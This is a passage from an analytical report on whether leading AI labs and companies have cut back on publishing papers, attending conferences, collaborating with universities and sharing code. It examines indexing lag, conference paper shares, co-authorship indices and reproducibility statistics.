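The reported fall at Google DeepMind is harder to attribute to chance. Strauss and colleagues counted each institution's generative AI papers from 2020 to 2024 and found some evidence of a general decline between 2023 and 2024. Leaving Meta aside, Google DeepMind had the largest fall, both in number of papers and as a proportion. It published 969 papers over five and a quarter years, or about 185 a year, so a fall of more than about 20% would be unlikely to occur by chance.

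The timing of the data collection is a problem because papers can take months or years to appear in a database with the right authors and employers attached. This delay, known as indexing lag, tends to make the most recent year look low in any count.

ETO's own practice suggests roughly how long the delay lasts. The project marked each year as complete or incomplete and calculated growth only from complete years. This left out the last two years in its profiles of Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Alphabet profile covers papers up to 2023, but its growth rate stops at 2021. For Anthropic those years are 2024 and 2022, and for OpenAI they are 2025 and 2023.

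Strauss and colleagues' data end on 31 March 2025, only three months after the end of 2024. By ETO's standard, that was much too early to compare 2024 with 2023, although the delays may differ because Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex while ETO combined several sources.

Even a modest delay in adding papers to a database can make a lab's output appear to fall by a statistically significant amount. Suppose a lab publishes 200 papers in each of 2023 and 2024. If the database has 95% of the 2023 papers and 75% of the 2024 papers, a researcher will find 190 and then 150, an apparent fall of 21% with a p-value of about 0.03. The low p-value means the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't account for papers the database hasn't added yet.

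Microsoft and three of the universities in the same chart also showed notable declines. Three leading computer science departments are unlikely to have written fewer papers on language models in 2024, when the subject was booming. The number of preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category more than tripled between 2021 and 2025, according to Maganur and Kejriwal. Papers missing from the data are a much better explanation for the universities' decline, and the same gaps probably account for part of Google DeepMind's.

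Delays may not account for the whole fall, because Google DeepMind's was steeper. ETO warns that delays particularly affect companies that are new or have recently begun to publish more, which doesn't describe Google. Strauss and colleagues' preference for peer-reviewed versions would even have inflated the 2024 count. A preprint from late 2023 counted toward 2024 if it appeared at a conference that year, and a preprint from late 2024 also counted toward 2024 if its conference version came out after March 2025.

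A difference between Google and the universities could still come from the database. After the April 2023 merger, many researchers began to give "Google DeepMind" as their employer, and software that listed Google and DeepMind separately might have failed to match some of their papers. Nobody seems to have tested this. The keyword search could also cause a difference, because it would miss a paper on a Gemini model if the title and abstract contained none of the search terms.

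Strauss and colleagues cite an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to stay competitive. The report makes it more plausible that the number of papers really fell, but it can't show by how much.

Google DeepMind probably published fewer generative AI papers in 2024, but the size of the drop is unknown. The evidence doesn't cover the company's other research, since the search would usually miss papers on topics such as weather forecasting or protein structure. Repeating the same OpenAlex search now could settle much of the question, because OpenAlex has had almost two years to add papers from 2024.

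Counts for 2025 are even weaker. ETO last updated its data on 14 October 2025 and has since archived it, so its figures for that year will stay incomplete. Strauss and colleagues cover only the first three months of the year. Maganur and Kejriwal's arXiv figures run to the end of the year but group papers by type of institution, not by company.

### Meta and Anthropic in recent years

The growth rates above cover Meta only up to 2021. Strauss and colleagues include Meta in their chart, but they did not search its website, probably missed most of its papers, and excluded it when they compared the declines. A fall in Meta's count on the chart could easily mean that the database correctly attributed fewer papers to the company, not that it published fewer.

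Neither the chart nor the long-run totals show whether Meta published more or fewer papers after 2021. Cottier and colleagues' 3,329 papers and ETO's 3,032 are totals for a decade or more, and a lab that published a great deal until 2021 and very little afterwards could still have a high total. ETO's yearly counts could show whether Meta's output rose or fell in 2022 and 2023, but the figures for the latest years are incomplete.

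Anthropic's output must have risen at first, because the company did not exist before 2021. ETO credits it with nine AI papers up to 2024 and gives no growth rate. Strauss and colleagues, who did search the company's website, found 62, or roughly 16 a year since its launch. They don't list Anthropic among the institutions with notable declines. Even if it had published a third fewer papers one year than the year before, the numbers would be too small to prove a change.

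### A count of AI start-ups

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint posted in July 2026 by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues, is the harshest recent assessment. It concerns how much these startups publish, rather than whether they publish less than before. Unicorns are private companies worth more than a billion dollars, and Ioannidis had studied them before. In 2015 he was the first to point out publicly that the blood-testing company Theranos, later exposed as a fraud, had no peer-reviewed research behind it.

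The results come from *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a news article in *China Science Daily*. The team looked at all 317 AI companies that had been unicorns between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, roles that usually involve leading the work or answering questions about it. They found 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, a total of 2,077.

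More than half the companies in the study received no citations. The top 5% received over 90% of all citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

The comparison of eight with 4,500 has limited value because the staff total includes people who don't do research, and most of the staff joined recently. A scientist who arrived in 2024 would have had to publish very quickly to reach five papers. Still, the figure suggests that a small group produces much of OpenAI's published research, in which case a few departures could noticeably reduce the number of papers.

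Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, objected that many start-ups publish their research as blog posts and technical reports because peer review takes months or years. The study did not track these formats. In his view, the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check and build on its results.

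Companies also disclose research in blog posts, which is a strong reason not to treat the 2,077 papers as a measure of everything they have disclosed. This is a weaker defence of the companies with no papers, because it would need evidence that their posts are usually as informative as journal articles, as some blog posts can be.

The study also leaves out most of the companies that publish heavily, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are not unicorns because their shares trade on the stock market. ETO's ten-year total for Alphabet is more than five times the total for all 317 start-ups, although ETO uses looser rules and counts any paper with a company author. The preprint therefore shows that publishing is rare among AI start-ups, but it can't show that the leading labs publish less than they used to, because it combines the papers from all years and includes only some of the labs.

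### Papers per employee

OpenAI is the lab for which public figures allow the best estimate of papers per employee.

The Information's figures of 375 OpenAI employees at the start of 2023 and 770 at the end give an average of around 570. Since OpenAI was growing, it is cautious to assume that it had no more than 375 employees in 2020. On that assumption, its papers per employee would have fallen by about a third between 2020 and 2023 even if it had published the same number of papers. With the 30% drop in papers in ETO's data, papers per employee would have fallen by more than half.

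The fall in papers per employee is much harder to attribute to chance than the fall in papers. If OpenAI went from 20 papers to 14, the p-value for that fall alone would be 0.39. But OpenAI would have needed to publish about 30 papers to keep pace with its staff growth, and the p-value for publishing 14 instead would be below 0.05.

Papers fell by 30%, so papers per researcher could have held steady only if the research staff had also shrunk by 30%. That is very unlikely for a company that doubled in size in a single year, even though not all the new employees were researchers.

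The ratio of papers to employees has probably fallen further since. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, nearly six times as many as at the end of 2023. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* collected 180 publications from the whole decade, so the number of papers is unlikely to have grown sixfold too. Papers per researcher have probably fallen less, because much of the hiring was outside research.

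Anthropic grew even faster, from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. To keep the same number of papers per employee, it would have needed to publish about three and a half times as many. It may not have done so, but no published yearly figures are good enough to check.

There is no usable data on how staff numbers at Google and Meta changed over time. ETO counted people whose online profiles suggested they worked on AI, but it gives only one figure per company. Its count for Alphabet was 5,658. The method clearly misses many people at younger companies. It found 171 AI workers at OpenAI and 11 at Anthropic, which had hundreds of employees by then.

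## Did companies withdraw from the main conferences and from joint work with universities?

Companies as a whole did not withdraw from the main conferences. Their share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen, but the conferences have grown so much that the number of papers with a company author has probably risen. Google, however, appears to have had fewer papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2021. Joint papers with universities became rarer at AAAI and IJCAI after about 2020, while on arXiv they grew about as fast as AI preprints in general.

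### The rise up to 2020

A few years ago, the usual worry was that companies were taking over the conferences. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had become more prominent at the major AI conferences since deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, made unexpected progress in 2012.

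In 2023 the two researchers and Neil Thompson extended the argument in *Science*, writing that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research requires, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT IDE, the MIT centre where Ahmed and Thompson worked. They found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

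Those figures stop in 2020, in the middle of the period when Coakley and colleagues found that the industry share peaked. Their data run to 2024 and cover five conferences, where the share of experimental papers with a company author was higher in 2024 than in 2014 but well below its peak. The *Science* article was right about the long rise, but the share had already begun to fall by the time the article was published.

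Both results apply only to the best-known conferences. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* charts all the AI articles in OpenAlex whose authors' institutions could be identified, and finds that only a small minority have an author from a company. Companies concentrate on the most prestigious conferences, so a change there can matter to the field even if it barely changes the overall share.

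### Fewer papers, or only a smaller share?

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the chart they cite shows percentages. Industry's percentage can fall while its number of papers rises, if the total number of papers is growing.

If the total number of papers doubles, the share has to fall by more than half before the number of papers it represents falls. Coakley and colleagues list the total for every year, which is enough to calculate how far the share would have had to fall by 2024, when the five conferences published 12,026 papers. The last column uses a peak of 45% as an example because their article plots the yearly shares without listing them.

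| If the share peaked in | Papers that year | Fall in the share needed for fewer industry papers in 2024 | With a 45% peak, the 2024 share would have to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,620 | 70% | 14% |
| 2019 | 4,695 | 61% | 18% |
| 2020 | 5,921 | 51% | 22% |
| 2021 | 6,616 | 45% | 25% |

The true thresholds are slightly harder to reach because the industry share covers only experimental papers. The number of these papers grew a little faster than the total as purely theoretical papers became less common.

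A fall in the share of papers with a company author to 25% or below seems unlikely, though the evidence against it is not strong. In the random sample of 160 papers that Coakley and colleagues checked by hand, 42.5% had a company author. Suppose the share was 45% from 2018 to 2021, 25% in 2024 and 35% in the other years. The average over the whole dataset would then be about 37%, which is below 42.5% but within the sample's margin of error of about eight points, so such a fall remains possible. Anyone with the team's public dataset could check this by counting the industry papers in each year.

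The number of industry papers may well have dipped in 2022. The conferences grew by only 6% that year, so a drop in industry's share from 45% to 42% would have been enough to reduce the number. By 2024 the total had grown by another 72%, so the number of industry papers would have stayed down only if their share had kept falling steeply.

### Counts for individual labs

The industry share is almost no help in judging whether OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew, because they publish so little. Each has averaged roughly 16 or 17 papers of all kinds a year. If both had sent all of these to the main conferences and then stopped completely, the industry share in 2024 would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published comparable yearly conference counts for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

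Google publishes enough conference papers for its output to be measured, and it announces its own totals. Synced (2021), an AI news site, reported that 177 of the 2,344 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 were from Google, 116 from Microsoft and 81 from DeepMind. After DeepMind and Google Brain merged, Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) gave a total of over 175 papers for the whole company, including DeepMind.

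The two 2021 figures add up to 258, but this counts twice any paper with authors at both Google and DeepMind. The combined total fell by nearly a third between 2021 and 2025 if there were no such papers, and by about a quarter if there were 25. The drop would be small enough to put down to chance only if there were more than about 40. So Google probably had fewer papers at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2021, which is some of the best evidence that a leading lab cut back on conference papers.

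Google and DeepMind's share of the conference's papers fell much further, from around 10% in 2021 to just over 3% in 2025. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, compared with 2,344 of 9,122 in 2021. Because of this growth, Google and DeepMind's share would have more than halved even if they had published as many papers there as in 2021.

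At ICLR, by contrast, Google's paper counts don't fit a steady retreat. *Google at ICLR 2022* (Armato, 2022) reported nearly 100 papers from the company, about 9% of the conference. *Google at ICLR 2024* (Google Research, 2024) reported over 85, or about 4%, and *Google at ICLR 2025* (Google Research, 2025) reported over 125. The drop in the number of papers between 2022 and 2024 is small enough to be chance, and the number rose in 2025.

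These totals are easy to misread because Google doesn't always include the same teams. *Google at NeurIPS 2024* (Google Research, 2024) lists over 120 papers from Google Research, while Google DeepMind (2024) described its own work on a separate page. The following year's total of 175 is nearly 50% higher, but DeepMind's papers could explain the whole difference. The same problem affects *Google at ICML 2024* (Google Research, 2024), which reports more than 85 papers from Google Research.

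Some websites also count authors instead of papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* puts Google third, at 550, behind two Chinese universities. The 550 must be entries for individual authors, about three per paper, because Google announced only about 175 papers. Reading it as a count of papers would credit Google with a tenth of the conference.

### Joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI

A company can keep publishing but stop working with outsiders. Co-authorship matters for openness because a university researcher who works on a company project learns a lot that the paper leaves out, such as which approaches failed.

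Yamauchi and Katsurai found that joint papers by companies and universities made up a stable share of those at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2017. The share then rose until 2020 or 2021 and had fallen again by 2023. The number of joint papers fell too, because the two conferences were not growing. Coakley and colleagues counted 2,240 papers at them in 2021 and 2,217 in 2023.

Most of the companies with many joint papers are not leading labs. Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in China, had 612 joint papers over the fourteen years, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had 544. Meta had 98 and Google 57, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the top ten companies. Eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers are Chinese.

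Alibaba's papers alone rose and fell sharply:

| Joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not in the top five | 90 | 137 | 61 |
| Microsoft Research Asia | 34 | 80 | 79 | 101 |

Alibaba had 76 fewer joint papers in 2023 than in 2021, while Microsoft Research Asia had 22 more. Joint papers did decline, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta stopped working with universities. The data end in 2023, and AAAI's total grew by nearly half in 2024, so the number of joint papers may have recovered since.

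Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers differ in content from papers written without a company. They trained a language model to distinguish the two by their abstracts, using equal numbers of each. It was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. If joint papers disappeared, outsiders might therefore not lose a distinct kind of research, although abstracts seldom show whether the work depended on a company's computers or data.

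Research on language processing followed a similar course slightly later. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that the share of papers with an industry author stayed below 25% between 2002 and 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Over the whole period, about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had authors from outside industry, so the industry share in this field mainly measures joint work.

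*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that collaboration with industry rose in most of the five subfields it covers, and grew slightly in language processing from 2020 to 2024. The two studies can both be right, because the 2026 study appears to group the years in fives, and a five-year average can rise slightly even if the yearly figures peaked mid-period and then fell.

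None of these studies can distinguish a partnership between two organisations from one person with two jobs. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, analysed every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and noted that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a research position at a major AI lab. A professor who works part-time at a company can produce a "joint" paper without anyone else outside the company seeing its work. If a lab ended its university partnerships but kept its part-time professors, many of its papers would still count as collaborations.

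### Joint papers on arXiv

Researchers who stop submitting to conferences may still post preprints, so the arXiv study by Maganur and Kejriwal is a useful check. The table shows their counts after they reassigned the papers with unknown affiliations.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints in the AI category | 12,519 | 14,804 | 21,847 | 33,061 | 44,832 |
| Joint company and university papers | 3,332 | 3,985 | 5,370 | 8,356 | 12,380 |
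| Joint papers as a share of all | 27% | 27% | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| All papers with a company author, as a share of all | 36% | 35% | 32% | 35% | 36% |

The number of joint papers nearly quadrupled, but their share barely changed. The small year-to-year changes in that share mean little because each year's correction relies on a sample of only 50 papers, which gives the 2025 figure a margin of error of about five percentage points. Without the correction, the share of joint papers among those with known affiliations falls from 30% to 26%, though their number still nearly triples.

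The preprints therefore show no sign that companies in general stopped publishing or stopped working with universities after ChatGPT's release. As with the conferences, a few small labs could have withdrawn completely without affecting the totals.

### The Normalized Collaboration Index

Maganur and Kejriwal reach a more pessimistic conclusion than their counts alone suggest, because their Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI) compares the number of joint papers with the number that would exist if authors teamed up at random. This corrects for the growth in average team size, from 4.4 authors in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. Larger teams are more likely to include both a company researcher and an academic by chance, so the share of joint papers could hold steady even if the two groups were growing more reluctant to work together.

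Let *a* be the share of all authors who are academics and *c* the share who work for companies. If a paper's *k* authors came together at random, the chance that all of them were academics would be *a*ᵏ, and the chance that all worked for companies would be *c*ᵏ. Any other combination is a joint paper, so:

expected chance of a joint paper = 1 − *a*ᵏ − *c*ᵏ

The published formula has another term for authors who belong to neither group, but it equals zero because the study's estimates of *a* and *c* add up to one. Averaging the expected chance over all the papers in a month gives the expected share of joint papers, and then:

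NCI = observed share of joint papers ÷ expected share of joint papers

An index of 1 means that joint papers are as common as they would be if academic and company authors mixed at random. For example, take 100 papers, half with two authors and half with four, in a field where 70% of authors are academics and 30% work for companies.

- For a paper with two authors, the expected chance is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, so 21 of the 50 papers should be joint.
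- For a paper with four authors, it is 1 − 0.24 − 0.01 = 0.75, so about 38 of the 50 should be joint.

Random mixing would produce about 59 joint papers. If there are actually 20, the NCI is 20 ÷ 59, or 0.34.

In the arXiv data, the index was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the correction for unknown affiliations, and showed no lasting trend. Maganur and Kejriwal tested three subfields and found a significant trend only in human-computer interaction, where the index rose. In December 2025 the index fell to 0.006, because only 12 of the more than 3,000 papers in that month's data were joint papers. Maganur and Kejriwal treat that month's data as incomplete.

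They interpret the low values as evidence of a deepening divide between universities and companies. The values do show a divide, but random mixing is a very demanding standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues who work nearby, so the index would probably also be far below 1 for two groups of universities. The trend is more informative than the level, and it is flat, so it doesn't show that the divide is deepening.

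In calculating the index, Maganur and Kejriwal also assume that half of each joint paper's authors work for companies. Academics usually lead such papers, so the true proportion may be lower. Company authors would then be rarer and joint papers less likely by chance, which would raise the index modestly. For a typical team of five, with 20% of papers joint, reducing the company proportion from 50% to 30% raises the index from about 0.25 to 0.29.

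### How influence can grow while the share of papers falls

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured industry's influence by model size and test results as well as by conference papers. They found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model on standard tests such as image recognition and translation 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 onwards.

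A company can become more influential in these ways while its share of papers falls. When a university group publishes a study of how GPT-4 answers medical questions, the paper counts as academic, although OpenAI built the system and decided how much the group could learn about it. A hundred such papers would increase OpenAI's influence over what the field studies while reducing industry's share of the literature.

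Companies can also take part in university research by funding it, which authors' affiliations don't reveal. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) points out that earlier studies of large companies' presence in AI research relied on affiliations rather than funding. Such studies would miss a company-funded university paper unless a company employee was also an author.

Influence is also a poor guide to openness, because a company with a widely used model has great influence even if it discloses nothing about how the model works. The growth that the *Science* article documented is therefore compatible with companies becoming more open, less open or neither.

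### Sponsorship and attendance

Companies also take part in conferences as sponsors and exhibitors. *Successful Research in AI* (2019) treated the long list of corporate sponsors, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and Disney, as a sign that AI research was moving from universities to industry. Sponsorship does show that a company values the event, but it may value it mainly as a place to recruit. Google was a Diamond Sponsor of NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and had a booth each year, but it could have paid for both without submitting any papers.

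Demonstrations and talks can also give outsiders less to check than a paper. NeurIPS (2025) listed 20 demonstrations, 19 talks and panels and 11 workshops in its Expo, the part of the programme where companies present their work. Expo sessions don't go through the peer review that the conference's papers do, and a company can present a product without explaining how it built it.

Some of the attention a lab receives at a conference is for work it published long before. At NeurIPS 2024, two papers led by Google DeepMind researchers received Test of Time awards, which honour influential papers from about a decade earlier. Ilya Sutskever, who had since co-founded and left OpenAI, presented one of them, a 2014 paper from his time at Google on translating one sequence of words into another.

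## Do company papers describe their methods and share their code less than before?

Company papers at the main conferences describe their methods more fully than they did ten years ago, and many more of them come with code. University papers improved too and still appear to share code more often than company papers. These findings cover every paper with at least one company author. Nobody seems to have published separate figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta.

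### Companies and universities before 2018

Collberg and Proebsting (2016) report in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* that they asked a university team in 2012 for the program behind a security paper and got no reply. When they then requested it under the state's open records law, the university could not find the program and asked for $2,263.66 to search for the team's emails.

To find out how common this was, they examined 601 papers on computer systems, a field that includes databases and operating systems. They set aside the papers that did not rest on code, searched the web for the other papers' programs and emailed the authors when they found nothing. Student assistants then tried to build each program, which means turning its source code into something that runs. They succeeded within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the papers, and for 48.3% with no time limit. Including programs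 that the papers' authors believed would build with reasonable effort raised the figure to 54.0%.

Papers by company staff alone had a low success rate, and joint papers with universities were also below average. One company researcher replied that the employer owned the code. But missing code is weak evidence of secrecy, because academics had many other reasons for not sharing theirs. One had lost everything when three disks crashed at once, another had relied on a student who had since left, and one group stopped sharing because helping outsiders took more time than its own research.

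The first comparison for AI, *Standing on the Feet of Giants* (Gundersen, 2019), reached a similar result on weaker evidence. It covered 325 experimental papers from AAAI and IJCAI, 268 of them by academics alone. Academic papers scored higher on 15 of 16 items, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. With just 57 company papers, the gap on a typical item had to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant.

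### How Coakley and colleagues measured documentation

Coakley and colleagues, a team that includes Gundersen, used a language model to read their 56,800 papers. They developed its instructions using the 400 papers from 2013 to 2016 that people had already marked for 20 items. For each item, they wrote a question with examples of what counts as a yes or a no. They compared the model's answers with the human ones, studied the mistakes and rewrote the questions until accuracy stopped improving. The model also had to quote the passage that supported each answer.

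They tried 17 models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because processing every paper would cost an estimated $222, excluding the charge for its answers. They then dropped the items that the model could not answer reliably and those with too few yes or too few no examples among the 400 papers. The seven documentation items that remained are the reproducibility variables. Because they were selected for what software can recognise in a paper, they are not necessarily the seven that matter most to someone repeating the experiment.

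The table gives the model's precision (the share of its yes answers that were right) and recall (the share of real cases it found) on the 160 papers the team checked by hand.

| Does the paper ... | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| give access to its code? | 89% | 97% |
| use an open dataset? | 94% | 98% |
| explain how it divided the data? | 83% | 80% |
| contain pseudocode? | 89% | 100% |
| specify the hardware? | 95% | 98% |
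| name the software and its versions? | 72% | 93% |
| describe the experimental set-up? | 76% | 99% |

The model's answers are most reliable for datasets and hardware. About one in four of its yes answers on the experimental set-up was wrong. For code, judging by the percentages, the model counted 81 papers when only 74 qualified, so it slightly overstates how often authors release code.

### Documentation improved across the field

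An error of that size is too small to explain the change over the decade. The figures below cover all experimental papers at the five conferences, whoever wrote them.

| Share of experimental papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven items | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| None of the items | 3% | 0.3% |
| Public code | 13% | 69% |
| Open dataset | 68% | 91% |
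| Both code and an open dataset | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |

Human readers had found code in 29 of the 325 earlier papers (9%), so the low starting point is not an artifact of using the language model. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) also reports a rise, with the share of papers with code at least doubling between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control engineering.

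Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This figure deserves much less confidence. An earlier experiment, in which researchers tried to repeat published AI studies, had succeeded with 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, and with 5 of 15 that shared only data. For 2024, the estimate applies the first success rate to the 64% of papers with both and the second to the 27% with an open dataset but no code:

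0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

Papers without open data count for nothing in the calculation. The first success rate is based on only seven papers, so it could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The estimate also assumes that code from 2014 is as easy to run as code from 2024.

### The conferences' code policies and checklists

Companies may have shared more because conferences asked them to. In 2019 NeurIPS announced that it would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that test a new algorithm. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than half of accepted papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019 by the deadline for final versions. About 40% of the 2019 submissions had included code when first submitted.

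Company authors mostly submitted their papers without code and added it after acceptance. This may be because internal approval takes time, or because they were reluctant to release code before knowing whether the paper had been accepted. Academics released more code overall, but submitting without code did not seem to hurt the companies, whose papers were accepted at a higher rate than those from universities.

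NeurIPS also made authors fill in a reproducibility checklist in 2019. AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021 and ICML in 2023, while ICLR invited an optional statement from 2022. Coakley and colleagues tested whether these changes sped up the improvement. For each of the seven items at each of the five conferences, they fitted one trend line to the years before the change and another to the years after it. The later line was steeper in only 15 of the 35 cases, no more than would be expected by chance.

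The clearest exception was hardware. The share of NeurIPS papers that specify the hardware used had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year, and then rose by 11.7 points a year. Authors can easily add a sentence about their computers when a form reminds them to, whereas releasing code takes more work and sometimes requires an employer's permission.

Comparing slopes is a weak test of the code policy, though. If a new rule raises code sharing by 20 points in its first year and the old rate of growth then resumes, the slopes before and after the rule can be identical. Pineau and colleagues report a jump of this kind at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2019. Items that already scored high, such as open datasets, also had little room to improve faster. The results do show that sharing was growing well before the checklists, so the conferences' requirements cannot have started the trend.

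### The contest between academic and company papers

Coakley and colleagues compared the percentages for company and academic papers on each item, at each conference and in each year. Company papers had the higher percentage in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie.

They then asked how often chance alone would produce such a result. If a coin toss decided each of the 377 untied comparisons, company papers would win about 188 on average, and 200 or more 13% of the time (p = 0.13). The lead is therefore too small to show that either group documents its work better over the whole period.

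The test counts which group leads in each comparison but ignores the size of the lead. At AAAI in 2014 and 2016 and IJCAI in 2016, 10.9% of academic papers shared code, compared with 9.9% of company papers. Software versions were given in 10.7% of academic papers and 5.8% of company papers. The test counts each of these leads as one win, so a group could win most of the comparisons by tiny margins and lose the rest by wide ones.

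The p-value of 0.13 also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not. The same papers supply all seven results for a conference in a given year, and many of the same companies and research teams return the next year. The 377 comparisons therefore contain much less information than 377 independent ones would. Accounting for this would probably raise the p-value, further weakening the evidence for the companies' lead.

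Adding up eleven years also hides the shift in 2018, when company papers began to win more often. A count from the published list of winners shows how modest the reversal was in several years:

| | Academic papers ahead | Company papers ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 | 13 |
| 2018 | 17 | 18 |
| 2019 | 16 | 19 |
| 2022 | 16 | 19 |

Company papers had a much bigger lead in 2021 and 2023, roughly two to one, but the groups appear to have been about level again in 2024.

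Company papers lead over the whole period only because of one item, which is whether a paper explains how its data was divided. Company papers appear to have done this more often than academic papers in about 50 of the 54 cases. Without that item, academic papers would lead by roughly 173 to 150. Company papers already led on this item in 2014 and 2016, and it was among the hardest for the language model to judge.

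Much of the change after 2017 concerns open datasets. Company papers moved ahead on this item at AAAI in 2017 and at ICLR in 2019, and stayed ahead. But a paper can satisfy this item without the company releasing any of its own data.

### Code on its own

Code sharing matters most to the complaint about companies. In the list of winners, academic papers appear to have shared code more often than company papers at all five conferences in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Before that, company papers were sometimes ahead, including at NeurIPS in 2016, 2019 and 2021.

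The list gives no percentages, so the academic lead could be one point or twenty. Three smaller studies suggest that it can be large:

- *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a survey of papers from the language-processing conference EMNLP, found public code or data for 94% of academic papers and 75% of company papers.
- *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) found source code or a working program for 45.4% of purely academic papers and 31.3% of those with a company author. Graphics is a neighbouring field, and its habits may differ from those of AI.
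- *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) looked at 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, of which 69 had published their code. The odds that an all-company paper released code were only 22% of the odds for an all-academic paper.

The 22% in the last result compares odds, not release rates. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 80% of all-academic papers released code, for example, their odds would be four to one. The odds for all-company papers would be about 0.88 to one, a release rate of 47%. The estimate is rough, because the sample of 94 papers is also compatible with odds from about 5% to 90% of the academic ones.

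The definition of a company paper may explain why this gap is so much wider than in the study by Coakley and colleagues, which found the two groups about even. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* used the proportion of a paper's authors who worked for companies, which averaged 27%. In the same example, papers with a quarter of their authors at companies would have a release rate of 73%, only seven points below the all-academic rate. If a study puts every paper with a company author into one group, most of that group will be mixed papers like these, and the gap will be smaller. The language model also sometimes misidentifies who works for a company, which mixes the two groups and narrows the gap further.

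None of this shows that companies share less code than they used to. Companies contributed perhaps 40% of the experimental papers in 2024, when 69% of all such papers had code. Even if academics had shared code for 80% of their papers, companies would have had to share it for about 52% of theirs to produce that overall rate. The company rate at AAAI and IJCAI in the mid-2010s was around 10%.

### Are companies submitting only what they can afford to share?

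Company papers could look more open because, as Coakley and colleagues suggest, companies submit mainly work whose code no longer gives them an edge. They write that this work may be "essentially academic research", done by people with academic backgrounds who follow academic habits. Companies may also publish when releasing the code helps their strategy or reputation.

Selective publication can raise a company's code release rate even if no researcher changes their behaviour. For example, a company might publish 100 papers a year, half of them close to its products and half more academic. If 5 of the papers close to its products and 35 of the academic ones come with code, its release rate is 40%. If it then stops publishing the papers close to its products, the rate rises to 70%, but outsiders get half as many papers and five fewer sets of code.

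Companies have a motive to share less. Meta AI's *How the AI community can get serious about reproducibility* (2019) acknowledged that researchers sometimes failed to show their work for good reasons, such as proprietary code or data privacy. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, doubt that a company gains much by publishing a paper and keeping the code. They argue that this only delays competitors a little if the paper is detailed enough for them to rebuild the method, and that a less detailed paper has little scientific value. The first point underrates the delay, because a company that expects to lose a few months' lead by sharing its code may prefer not to submit the paper at all.

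The data fit the selection explanation only in part. Company papers began to catch up in 2018, when industry's share of conference papers was just reaching its peak, so the companies' later retreat cannot explain the early improvement. The number of company papers has probably grown since then, even though their share has fallen, but a company can publish more papers and still withhold its most valuable ones.

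The results for code are harder to explain by selection. If companies had filtered out the papers whose code they wanted to protect, their remaining papers should have gained most on academic ones in sharing code. Instead, academic papers appear to have shared code more often at every conference in the last three years of the data, while company papers did best at reporting how they divided their data. Selection may still have raised the company rate for code, but it does not seem to have been strong enough to close the gap.

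Selection by companies also cannot explain why academic papers improved. Universities supply most of the papers, so the rise from 13% to 69% could not have happened without them. A simpler explanation for most of the growth is that researchers in general changed their habits, including those at companies.

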